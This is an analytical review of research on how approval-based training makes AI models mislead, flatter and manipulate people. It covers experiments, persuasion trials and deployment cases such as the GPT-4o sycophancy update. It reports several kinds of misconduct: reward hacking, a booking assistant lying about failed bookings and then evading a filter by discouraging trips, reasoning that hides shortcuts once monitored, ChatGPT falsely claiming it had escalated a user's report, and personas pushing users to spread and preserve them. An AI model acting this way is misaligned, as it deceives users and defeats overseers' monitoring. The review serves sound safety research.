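*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how often a model produces four kinds of misleading text before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which is using true statements to give a false impression. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds became more frequent in a test set about marketplaces. Paltering is the hardest for an evaluator to penalise, because checking each sentence would turn up nothing false. The measurements don't establish that the misleading language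 earned the extra approval, because the answers may also have improved in other ways. To test that, evaluators would need to rate pairs of answers that differ only in, say, their weasel words.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is an evaluator, and language models learn to exploit its mistakes. The score keeps rising, but beyond some point the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

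This happens because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Suppose its training answers ran from 100 to 300 words, the longer ones were usually better, and it learned to add a point for every hundred words. The figures below are invented.

| Length in words | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.5 |

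For answers of up to 300 words, a higher score means a better answer. Nothing in training stops the model at that length, so it goes on to write longer answers, for which the reward model's rule no longer holds. The penalty for changing the language model too much helps because it keeps answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too strong, however, the language model learns little.

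Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 case of over-optimisation in which a reward model fitted to votes on a question-and-answer website led a language model to write longer, worse replies. Their own reading task is another example, whatever its other faults. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward model's score rose throughout training while true accuracy fell slightly.

Developers still deal with this problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, warns that reward-model scores are noisy and have no upper limit, and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. The recipe subtracted points for length and, as an outside check, tracked the reward score on a separate set of questions. The paper also reports that training on one widely used set of practice questions without filtering it noticeably damaged the model's other abilities,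 including coding.

A length penalty fixes only the one mistake that the developers already know about. The outside check is more general because it tests whether higher scores carry over to new questions, but those scores also come from a reward model. If a reward model overvalues a confident tone everywhere, scores will rise on both sets of questions and the check will miss the error.

To detect over-optimisation, developers need a measure that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. Known correct answers are the best measure where they exist. Human raters are less reliable than they seem, because the reward model learned from people like them. In the programming experiment, the model earned its reward by passing two simple tests, but it also fooled people who could write their own tests.

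### Safety data, filters and probes

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for manipulation. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training to try to stop the model from exploring harmful replies. These examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

The standard tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, were poor at detecting the manipulation. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble anything a gameable user would write. Adding safety data improved some models' scores, but they still behaved almost as badly in conversations with gameable users, which could be worse than if the data had had no effect.

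The other remedy was to have a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones, so that a thumbs-up on them no longer counted. The researchers tried four versions of this filter: a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that trained the first model against the vetoed replies. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly best.

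For the booking assistant, the filter changed the form of the behaviour. Without the filter, the model told users that failed bookings had succeeded. With it, the model began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter had removed the obvious lie but not this subtler way to avoid admitting the error. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, perhaps at the airport, but might never realise that the doubts served a purpose.

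In therapy-style talk and political questions, the model learned to give harmful replies even though the filter could detect most of them. The filter let borderline conversations through as harmless, and the model generalised from these to worse replies. The benefit of filtering may be smaller than measured, because GPT-4o-mini also did most of the harm scoring, so a reply subtle enough to pass the filter had a good chance of passing the final assessment too.

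Wen and colleagues tested a different approach, probing, which involves checking a model's internal activity instead of its text for signs of misbehaviour. An earlier probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain cue. On the model trained with RLHF, the same type of probe did little better than guessing, even after the researchers tried to improve it.

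They conclude that tests on deliberately corrupted models are a poor guide to misleading behaviour that arises unplanned. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned two distinct modes, one for good code and one for bad, which the probe could tell apart. The other model may have written programs that looked right without internally representing which ones were wrong. If so, no probe for dishonesty would help, and the evaluator would need a better way to check programs.

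### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble, either themselves or using other models. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. A shortcut, often called a reward hack, is a way to score well on a task without doing it properly.

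Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not produce any model Google released. During training, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

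As a rough guide, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

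Google did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This is still one small run and one comparison, and the exact percentages would probably differ in another model. But we should expect mentions to fall when the reasoning is penalised, because a penalty can act only on what it detects, and training could change the model's wording more easily than it could make the model give up a high-reward shortcut. Reed warblers have the same effect on cuckoos when they throw out eggs that look wrong. The cuckoos keep laying in their nests, but their eggs come to match the warblers' more closely. The booking assistant's filter is another case, though it made the behaviour less visible rather than the assistant's account of it.

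Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative must tolerate reasoning they dislike and correct the behaviour by other means. The policy also does not guarantee honest reasoning, since even at the start of the run about one shortcut in nine did not appear in the reasoning.

### What the reasoning shows about intent

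It is also tempting to treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of whether it intends to manipulate anyone. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private space to reason before it replied. They had not used this kind of reasoning in training, so no reward had shaped it directly. With gameable users, the model often planned to influence them and almost always justified this as being for their own good. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives an example in which the model intends to make quitting sound like a bad idea and to leave out the negative consequences.

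The model's reasoning, read literally, is a plan, but it may have been an excuse for a habit of giving harmful replies that the model had already learned. The model would justify whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the user's situation, and it defended its harmful replies in the same way when asked about them afterwards. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and decline to draw firm conclusions from it.

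Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, takes a similar view of more recent systems. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says the evidence suggests that current models mostly seek reward and the approval of whatever grades them, rather than secretly working towards a lasting goal. He adds that a model with such a goal could behave identically in a test. The test for intent mentioned earlier, blocking the usual trick to see whether the model finds another way, might distinguish the two. The booking assistant did find another way when the filter blocked its lies, but only through training, so selection could explain the result without any plan.

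## Controlled trials of AI influence on human and AI judges

The training experiments followed models as they learned, whereas controlled trials start with a trained model and measure how much it changes people's judgements. In most of these trials, researchers tell the model what to argue for, so the results show how much it can influence people when instructed to, but not that it would learn to do this from reward.

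### Political opinions

The largest trials concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

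Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

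| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model picks the reply (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Instruction to make information up (largest Llama model) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 points |

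The last row suggests that the models' persuasiveness did not come from false claims. The most persuasive models filled their replies with claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that makes 25 claims in one conversation presumably has to include weaker ones, so the inaccuracy would be a by-product of making so many claims. However, the instruction to make up information added few false claims, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

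The reward model in the second row is the closest these trials come to influence learned from reward. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, the reward model predicted how much each would change the person's mind, and the person saw the one with the highest prediction. This method selects replies for their influence but leaves the language model unchanged. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it added only about 0.6 points.

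A model that combined the most effective methods could move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The participants were paid and had agreed to talk about politics, and few people may choose to have such a conversation otherwise. The opinion scale also doesn't distinguish people the model informed from people it misled.

### Advisers with hidden objectives

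The distinction is clearer when a model secretly works against the person it is advising. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. One tried to help, another had instructions to secretly push a harmful option, and the third had similar instructions plus a set of psychological tactics. Participants considered imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones.

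| Change after the conversation | Helpful adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The table uses the figures from the paper's results section. For harmful switches in decisions about money, the abstract gives different figures, 35.8% with the helpful adviser and 62.3% with the hidden objective, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27. The effect is large with either set of figures. Part of it comes from losing the helpful adviser's guidance, and a group with no adviser would have shown how much.

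The added tactics hardly changed how often people switched, and they may have made the adviser's hidden motive easier to notice. Among people who discussed money, 13% of those whose adviser had only a hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose adviser also had tactics. Nobody asked them about motives, so more may have been suspicious. Most still called the adviser helpful. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 39 people.

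Google DeepMind ran much larger trials of Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. Two groups talked to a model with a covert goal. For one group, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, and for the other, it had instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, including by committing money.

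The model changed beliefs and behaviour, though the results differed between subjects and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A monitor that counts flattery or false urgency could therefore miss a very influential model or flag one that isn't. Fair arguments may partly explain the inconsistent link between tactics and influence, since the measure of influence included any change of mind, whatever its cause.

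The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an investment experiment in which biased AI recommendations turned some people away from the best option, which they would have chosen on their own. The researchers conclude that telling customers AI is being used doesn't protect them enough, because what matters is the objective behind the advice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice can influence people even when the AI has no hidden objective. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

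They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic version of this model endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical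 advice.

None of the experiments had a neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from praise making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Each experiment also covered only a single reply or conversation. Someone who goes back to the same model for months might learn to discount its praise or come to depend on it.

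Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Training a model on such ratings could turn even a small preference among raters into a strong habit in the model, as in the earlier sycophancy calculation.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written a reply and told others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Low trust reported in a survey is therefore weak evidence that someone can resist a model's influence.

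A model can also influence people when its only task is to summarize someone else's writing. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries tended to be more positive. The study is closer to everyday use than trials that instruct a model to persuade, but it doesn't show whether the positive tone came from training on approval or from the text the model first learned from.

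### Doctors, consultants and code reviewers

Most people in these trials were forming an opinion or making a personal choice rather than overseeing a system. Doctors who assess an AI's diagnosis are closer to being overseers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

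Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors given good ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Some of this loss may come from missing out on good advice, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

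In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

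The table covers the cases in which either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong: doctor corrected the answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| AI wrong, doctor right: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 | 2 of 25 |

Relying on the sources was reasonable. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A reed warbler also does well on average by accepting eggs that resemble its own, but this leads it to accept a cuckoo egg that is a close enough copy. If training rewarded a model for doctors' approval, the training would favour sources that look supportive, whether or not they are.

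The researchers did not randomly vary the sources, though. A doctor who already found a wrong answer plausible may have read its sources more generously, in which case the sources were not what changed the doctor's mind. The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without the AI, so Chanda and colleagues may slightly overstate the AI's benefit.

Explanations may not stop biased AI advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove this effect.

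An early experiment with GPT-4 did include people who worked without AI. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that participants who used the model for a business problem beyond its abilities did 23% worse than those who worked without it. Even those who had been warned that the model could be wrong did not challenge its output.

Reviewers who challenge a model may only get more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its recommendation, the model supplied more figures in support. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, and after further questions it used a wider mix of arguments. The study had no comparison group, and Walsh doesn't report how often consultants accepted a wrong answer, so it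 is better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of whether the arguments worked. Checking claims outside the chat still seems a sensible precaution, because the model can't respond to the check with more persuasion.

Much less is known about people who review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) notes that evidence is limited on how reviewers turn concerns about such code into decisions. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is relevant, but its ten students judged short, self-contained programs. An engineer reviewing a change to a large product may know the code better, but usually has more of it to check and other work waiting.

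### AI judges and debate

AI judges lack some human weaknesses but have others of their own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, making the answers longer without adding information. Two of the three model judges preferred the longer answers 91% of the time, while GPT-4, a stronger judge, did so only 9% of the time. That doesn't mean GPT-4 would resist other tricks.

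More recent models still respond to how someone presents a choice. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading models on a decision-making task originally designed for people. A nudge is a small change in presentation, such as making one option the default. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that the models reacted to nudges much more strongly than people did. The models were choosing between options rather than grading another model's work, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI judges. But a model that learned to please an AI judge could presumably exploit similar cues.

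One possible defence is to give the judge two models that argue against each other. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this using people as both debaters and judges. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

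When the researchers compared these results with those from AI debaters, they found signs that more skilled debaters make debates more accurate, but a more skilled single adviser is more misleading. This is a reason to expect debate to become more useful as models improve. An honest debater can point out the flaw in a misleading argument, but a judge with only one adviser has to find it alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. A likely reason is that each debater had an opponent that had the story and could quote from it. In the political trials, by contrast, the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

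Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a single adviser when the researchers chose at random which answer the adviser would defend. Debate also beat letting the AI judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but the results of this comparison were mixed on other tasks. Debaters can easily settle a dispute about a story by quoting a passage, but it is less clear what would settle a dispute about whether a large program is safe.

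### Warning people during the conversation

A warning could also make the human judge harder to influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupts with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then adds a small tag to each reply that uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure. A user who opens a tagged reply sees the flagged phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

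In the trial, 488 Americans asked a model for advice. The model had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. A randomly chosen 238 of them had DISARM. On a scale from 0 to 100, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's objective without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After the researchers allowed for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

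People with DISARM also trusted the model's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their intention to follow its advice fell less sharply. They challenged the model's motives in fewer than one in twenty messages, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance. Those who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but the researchers could not tell whether resisting protected people or whether people who were already unconvinced resisted more.

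DISARM took its labels from the model's own plan, in which the model chose a tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply. A real interface would lack this advantage, and a model that had learned from reward to influence people might have no such plan to read. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The 78% is therefore closer to what a very good detector could achieve than to what a detector available now could.

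The control group had no warning, so the opening notice alone, without the tags, might explain much of the effect. Every participant also talked to a manipulative model, so the trial measured the benefit of correct warnings but not the harm from false ones. This harm could outweigh the benefit if manipulation is rare, as with warblers that throw out their own eggs. To measure the harm, researchers would have to give some participants an honest adviser and a detector that makes mistakes, and count how often they reject good advice.

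## Case reports and usage data from deployed AI systems

Reports from ordinary use avoid the artificial set-up of a trial, but they usually lack a comparison group. Some of the most informative reports come from AI companies, which know how they trained a model and can see how large numbers of people respond to it.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat (2025) reports that ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea a user had and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. The next day it began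 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

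OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI measures clicks, among other things, in such trials, so a model that had learned to get clicks would also tend to do well in them. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well, which it now calls the wrong decision. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

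This is probably the best evidence from real use that training on approval can produce flattery, because OpenAI changed the reward and the new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It doesn't show how much the clicks contributed, since restoring the old version reversed every change at once, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a comparison that isolates their effect. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and to have found differences that could explain the flattery.

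Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The model's sycophantic replies did break OpenAI's published guidelines. But a learned habit of agreeing could have produced the same replies, so the episode isn't good evidence that the model had goals.

### Attachment to a retired model

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users were still campaigning for its return eight months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign, describes users asking for the model back during a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it.

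Attachment of this kind could make a company slower to withdraw a model with a known fault, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The campaigner also praised GPT-4o for following jokes and tone in a live video conversation, which would be a reason to like it even if it never flattered anyone. The campaign is weak evidence about typical users, since those who switched models without regret have no reason to post about it.

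### Characters that led users to spread them

In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a survey of an unusual kind of attachment to chatbots. She had set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots, and read hundreds of accounts or more, mostly on Reddit. Many followed a pattern that she thought was related to psychosis but distinct from it. The users had what she calls spiral personas, chatbot characters that typically claim to be self-aware, constantly use the spiral as a symbol, and persuade users to promote the characters' apparent interests. Some users posted prompts that evoked more such characters.

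Lopez thinks psychosis is the exception and that many cases are fairly harmless. She still considers most of them parasitic, mainly because the character reinforces the user's false beliefs. She uses "parasitic" to mean a close relationship that harms the user, which is a looser standard than biologists use for manipulation.

She describes a typical case as follows, though she says the stages vary in timing and order.

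| Month in 2025 | What happens |
|---|---|
| April | The user reports that a character in ChatGPT has "awakened" |
| May | The user introduces the character on Reddit and starts writing posts with it |
| June | The pair begin a project, such as spreading prompts, saving the character so that it can continue elsewhere, or campaigning for AI rights |
| July | The character writes almost all of the user's posts, and sometimes talks to other users' characters |

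Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and a sharp rise at the start of April. Most seemed to begin with GPT-4o. The flattering update came out more than three weeks after the rise began, so it can't have started the rise. Lopez suspects an earlier update, on 27 March. Users also credit a feature that lets ChatGPT remember past conversations, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, which also seems slightly too late.

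Such a sudden rise fits a change in the model better than spread from one user to another, which would normally build up from a few cases. But in the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a prompt from someone else. She tried a few of these prompts on a later model, GPT-5, and about half produced a similar character. The prompts can therefore help the characters move to another model, though it would be useful to know how often other prompts on similar themes also produce them.

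The survey is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common or harmful it is. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 5,000 cases would be one user in 100,000. Lopez searched public posts, so she would have missed anyone who talked to such a character only in private. This weakens the claim that the characters lead people to post, because her search would give that impression even if most users with such characters never posted.

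There was also no control group. Lopez names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she cannot show that they raise the risk without checking how common they are among similar Reddit users who had no such character. One also cannot tell from the posts whose idea a project was. Lopez thinks most of these users were not the sort of people to start one, but people do take up new causes without a chatbot's encouragement.

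### One long transcript and reports from clinics

A complete transcript can show how a chatbot responds as a delusion develops. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

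When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. Neither statement was true. A user who reports a fault is acting as an overseer, and a false assurance like this could stop them from reporting it in a way that reaches the developer. One transcript can't show whether training on approval produced the assurance.

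*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first episode of psychosis. If first-episode patients make up a smaller share of the centre's other psychosis patients, this would suggest that they are especially vulnerable. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions.

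The logs show that the chatbots agreed, but not what would have happened if they hadn't. People who are becoming ill may also talk to chatbots more, just as animals that already take risks may be more likely to catch *Toxoplasma*.

### Predictions from parasitology

Raymond Douglas asked in February 2026 whether calling these characters parasites helps predict anything. In *Persona Parasitology*, he argues that the parasite is the underlying pattern of information and the character is more like a symptom. If so, a character could be sincerely kind while belonging to a pattern that spreads in a way that harms users.

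His predictions start from the idea that a parasite's route to new hosts affects how much it can harm its current host and still spread. A character that depends on a long private relationship needs its user to stay well enough to keep talking. One that spreads through the user's posts needs the user only while the posting lasts. A pattern that spreads by getting text into the training data of future models no longer needs the user once the text is online. Where AI systems pass a pattern directly to each other, harm to people doesn't slow its spread.

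| Prediction | Douglas's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains appear, each suited to one route | A pattern can't easily be good at every route |
| Useful traits, such as seeking to continue and spreading prompts, stay stable while symbols change | Traits that help a pattern move between models survive the move, while the symbols are mostly arbitrary |
| Subtler forms appear within months if companies suppress the obvious ones | The forms that get past the filters are the ones that spread |
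| Cases become either very mild or very harmful | Patterns that need people become gentler, and those that don't can do more damage |

Douglas is least sure of the fourth prediction and considers the first the easiest to test. If the characters still looked and behaved alike in late 2026, and appealed to the same kind of people, that would be evidence against strong selection. Finding that individual characters commonly used several routes would also count against his approach. He allows that strains might take longer to separate if the phenomenon stayed small, because there would have been few rounds of copying.

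The evidence on Douglas's predictions is weak, but it doesn't favour them. One reader commented under the essay, without giving figures, that new cases seem to have stopped appearing at scale after GPT-4o was gone. The reader concludes that the behaviour came from simple habits that training had given that model, not from a personality that could move between models. If the comment is right, the patterns did not sustain themselves on other models, which distinct strains would have to do. Douglas had listed the frequent replacement of models as one reason his predictions might fail.

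A fall in public cases could have other causes, however. Forums may have removed the posts, or users may have moved to private groups. Under the third prediction, the characters should also become harder to spot, so fewer visible cases can't show whether the predictions are right. Someone could repeat Lopez's search on the same forums and record each character's model, route and apparent effect on its user. Until someone does this, the predictions are unconfirmed rather than refuted.

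On 15 July 2026, new rules took effect in China that forbid AI companion services to pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence. The same day, at least two large platforms removed AI companions that users had created. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people about their AI partners and describes how some users tried to get around the removal by moving theirs to programs on their own computers, along with chat logs of a million characters or more. Others felt that a copy wouldn't be the same and said goodbye. The companions that survived did so because people deliberately saved them, which doesn't require the selection for evasive strains that Douglas has in mind.

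### Signs of influence in 1.5 million conversations

Company records can supply the denominator that surveys of public posts lack. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Douglas was one of the researchers. To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. One model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

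- **Distorted beliefs**, as when Claude confirms a delusion.
- **Distorted value judgements**, as when a user relies on Claude to decide who is right or wrong.
- **Distorted actions**, as when a user hands over personal decisions or has Claude write every message to a partner.

The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a conversation rarely shows what the user really values or did next. They separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

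| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% |

The other two severe risks were rarer than distorted beliefs, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Even low rates could affect many people, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

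Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who later regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. But rare events are also easy to overcount. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This measure counts a "severe" as agreement even if the person chose "moderate". If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,500 as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

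When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude tended to agree with what they already thought, including claims of persecution or a divine mission, and seldom invented anything. Users usually sought this agreement and then built on it, so it is hard to say how much of the change in their beliefs Claude caused. In most cases the risk grew as the conversation went on. Some users later ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, but some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once.

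### How users rated these conversations

The same difference appears in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, probably because many had already noticed and regretted it.

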